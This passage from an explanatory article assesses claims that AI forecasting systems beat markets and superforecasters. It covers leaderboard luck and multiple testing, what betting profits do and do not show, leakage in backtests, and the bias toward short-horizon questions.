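Only Cassi and the superforecasters have 95% intervals that lie entirely on the better side of the due-date price. Their p-values are 0.004 and 0.017, and the next lowest is 0.035. With 527 entries, a few such results are bound to occur by luck.

Suppose 100 bots have no edge over the market. Each answers 99 questions, and its score relative to the market has a standard deviation of 18 points across questions, as in the spring season at Metaculus. Each bot's average has a standard error of 1.8 points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is typically about 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so the best bot will seem to beat the market by about 4.6 points per question. Someone who tested only that bot would get a one-sided p-value of about 0.006 and conclude that it had skill.

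With 527 such bots, the best would typically seem to be 5.6 points ahead. Among real bots, the luckiest would have a smaller lead from luck, because many of them use the same few language models and so are not independent.

After Dominus corrected for the number of tests, using a standard method that limits the share of false discoveries, no entry clearly beat the market. The post still treats the results for Cassi and the superforecasters as more credible than other results that could be luck, because other people had named both before the test. This is a good argument for the superforecasters, whom the institute recruited before they made any forecasts on the benchmark. It is much weaker for Cassi, because the institute named it in July for being at the top of the leaderboard, and many of the same questions also counted in the August test.

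Months before the parity claim, a respondent to one of the institute's surveys, quoted by Good Judgment, warned of this problem on ForecastBench: "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." But luck is a poor explanation for the whole pattern. By July, the benchmark's early results ranked 17 entries above the superforecasters on dataset questions, and systems from several companies were close to them overall.

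The best way to keep luck from inflating the winner's score is to choose the winner on one set of questions and score it on another, as Metaculus does when it selects its bot team. Someone buying forecasts could pick a system on last season's results and judge it only on the next season's.

### What betting profits show

Some developers cite trading profits instead of forecasting scores. A co-founder of Preseen used AI to help turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to Hindustan Times. FutureSearch, another forecasting company, made 6% on a $100,000 portfolio between June and September 2026.

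A forecasting score can be converted into a betting profit. Suppose a contract costs $m$ dollars and pays $1 if an event happens, and a bettor gives the event probability $p$. The Kelly rule, the strategy that makes money grow fastest in the long run, multiplies the bettor's wealth by $p/m$ if the event happens and by $(1-p)/(1-m)$ if it doesn't, before fees. The logarithm of wealth therefore grows by exactly the bettor's head-to-head score against the market, divided by 100.

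On this scale, turning $35 into $1.94 million is a gain of 1,092 points. A bettor who gained five points per bet would need about 220 bets, or roughly one a day for seven months. A 6% gain is about six points in total, and in spring the two Metaculus teams typically differed by more than that on a single question. If FutureSearch bet more cautiously than the Kelly rule recommends, its edge was larger than the 6% gain suggests, but its record is still short.

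If every price were exactly right, the bettor with the larger profit would have had an expected wealth of $35 whatever the strategy, and so a chance of at most $35/1{,}940{,}000$, or about 1 in 55,000, of reaching $1.94 million. That would be strong evidence of skill if the bettor had been picked in advance, but we hear about bettors like this because they won. Millions of Americans use Kalshi and its rival Polymarket, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). If a million of them had each staked $35 as boldly as possible, up to 18 would have become this rich by luck. Most people don't bet that way, so skill remains the likelier explanation.

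Even a skilled bettor's profit doesn't show how good the forecasts are in general. Bettors choose their questions, and they can make money by reacting to news faster than others or by finding neglected, badly priced markets. A government that wants a forecast on a particular war needs a system that is good at that question. A person, rather than the AI, may also have chosen the bets. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports hearing from a founder whose company was beating the stock market by 25%, and acknowledges that this could be luck.

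### Leakage in tests on past events

Developers do not want to wait months to learn whether a change has improved their system, so they often run it on past questions. Such a test is called a backtest. Its main weakness is leakage, which means that information about the outcome reaches the forecaster. This can happen in several ways:

- The model's training data include news from after the event. Telling the model to ignore what it knows does not reliably work.
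- The search tool returns a page that carries an old date but has since been updated.
- The wording of the question gives something away. Few people would write a question today about whether an obscure bank failed in 2023 unless something had happened to it.

A little leakage can change a ranking. Suppose a system has a true Brier score of 0.100, and leaks reveal the answer to one question in 20. Its score on those questions drops to zero, so its measured score is 0.095. That improvement of 0.005 is as large as Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on market questions.

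Backtests also invite the overfitting that comes from reusing a test set, even if nothing has leaked.

Live contests avoid the first kind of leakage because nobody knows the answers yet. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says training data cannot contaminate ForecastBench for this reason. The Metaculus comparisons have the same advantage, so their results deserve more weight than a company's own backtest. The Financial Times test of interest-rate forecasts was a backtest, with controls on what the system could know.

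### Why short-horizon questions dominate

Live contests can score only questions that have been settled, and most of those had a short horizon. Metaculus's seasons and the Cup each cover about four months. ForecastBench also includes questions about later dates, but only 57 of the 90 market questions from its 2024 human round had been settled two years later.

Scoring only the questions settled so far can also distort a record. Suppose 100 questions each ask whether some event will happen within ten years, and each event has a 10% chance of happening, spread evenly over the decade. After two years, about two of the events have happened, and only those two questions are settled because the other 98 events could still occur. A forecaster who correctly said 10% every time now has a Brier score of 0.81, while one who always said 100% has a perfect score of 0. An organiser can prevent this by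 scoring all the questions together after the deadline.

Accuracy usually falls as the forecast horizon grows, but it can fall more slowly for some forecasters than for others. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues that found superforecasters could tell events from non-events 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Nobody has measured whether AI systems keep their accuracy in the same way over several years. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic thinks people still have an edge at that range.

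Other kinds of question are also largely untested. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tried them about a year earlier. A conditional question might ask how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash. The institute is preparing a new test. It is also using a computer strategy game to study causal forecasts, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

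Forecasts of AI progress have a poor record, whether people or AI systems made them. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in summer 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous open problems in mathematics, that year. Some experts reply that a 5% event should happen one time in 20, and that the many underestimates of AI may be a single mistake. This is possible, because one wrong belief about the speed of progress affects every question on the subject. If the errors on 20 such questions have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the questions provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.
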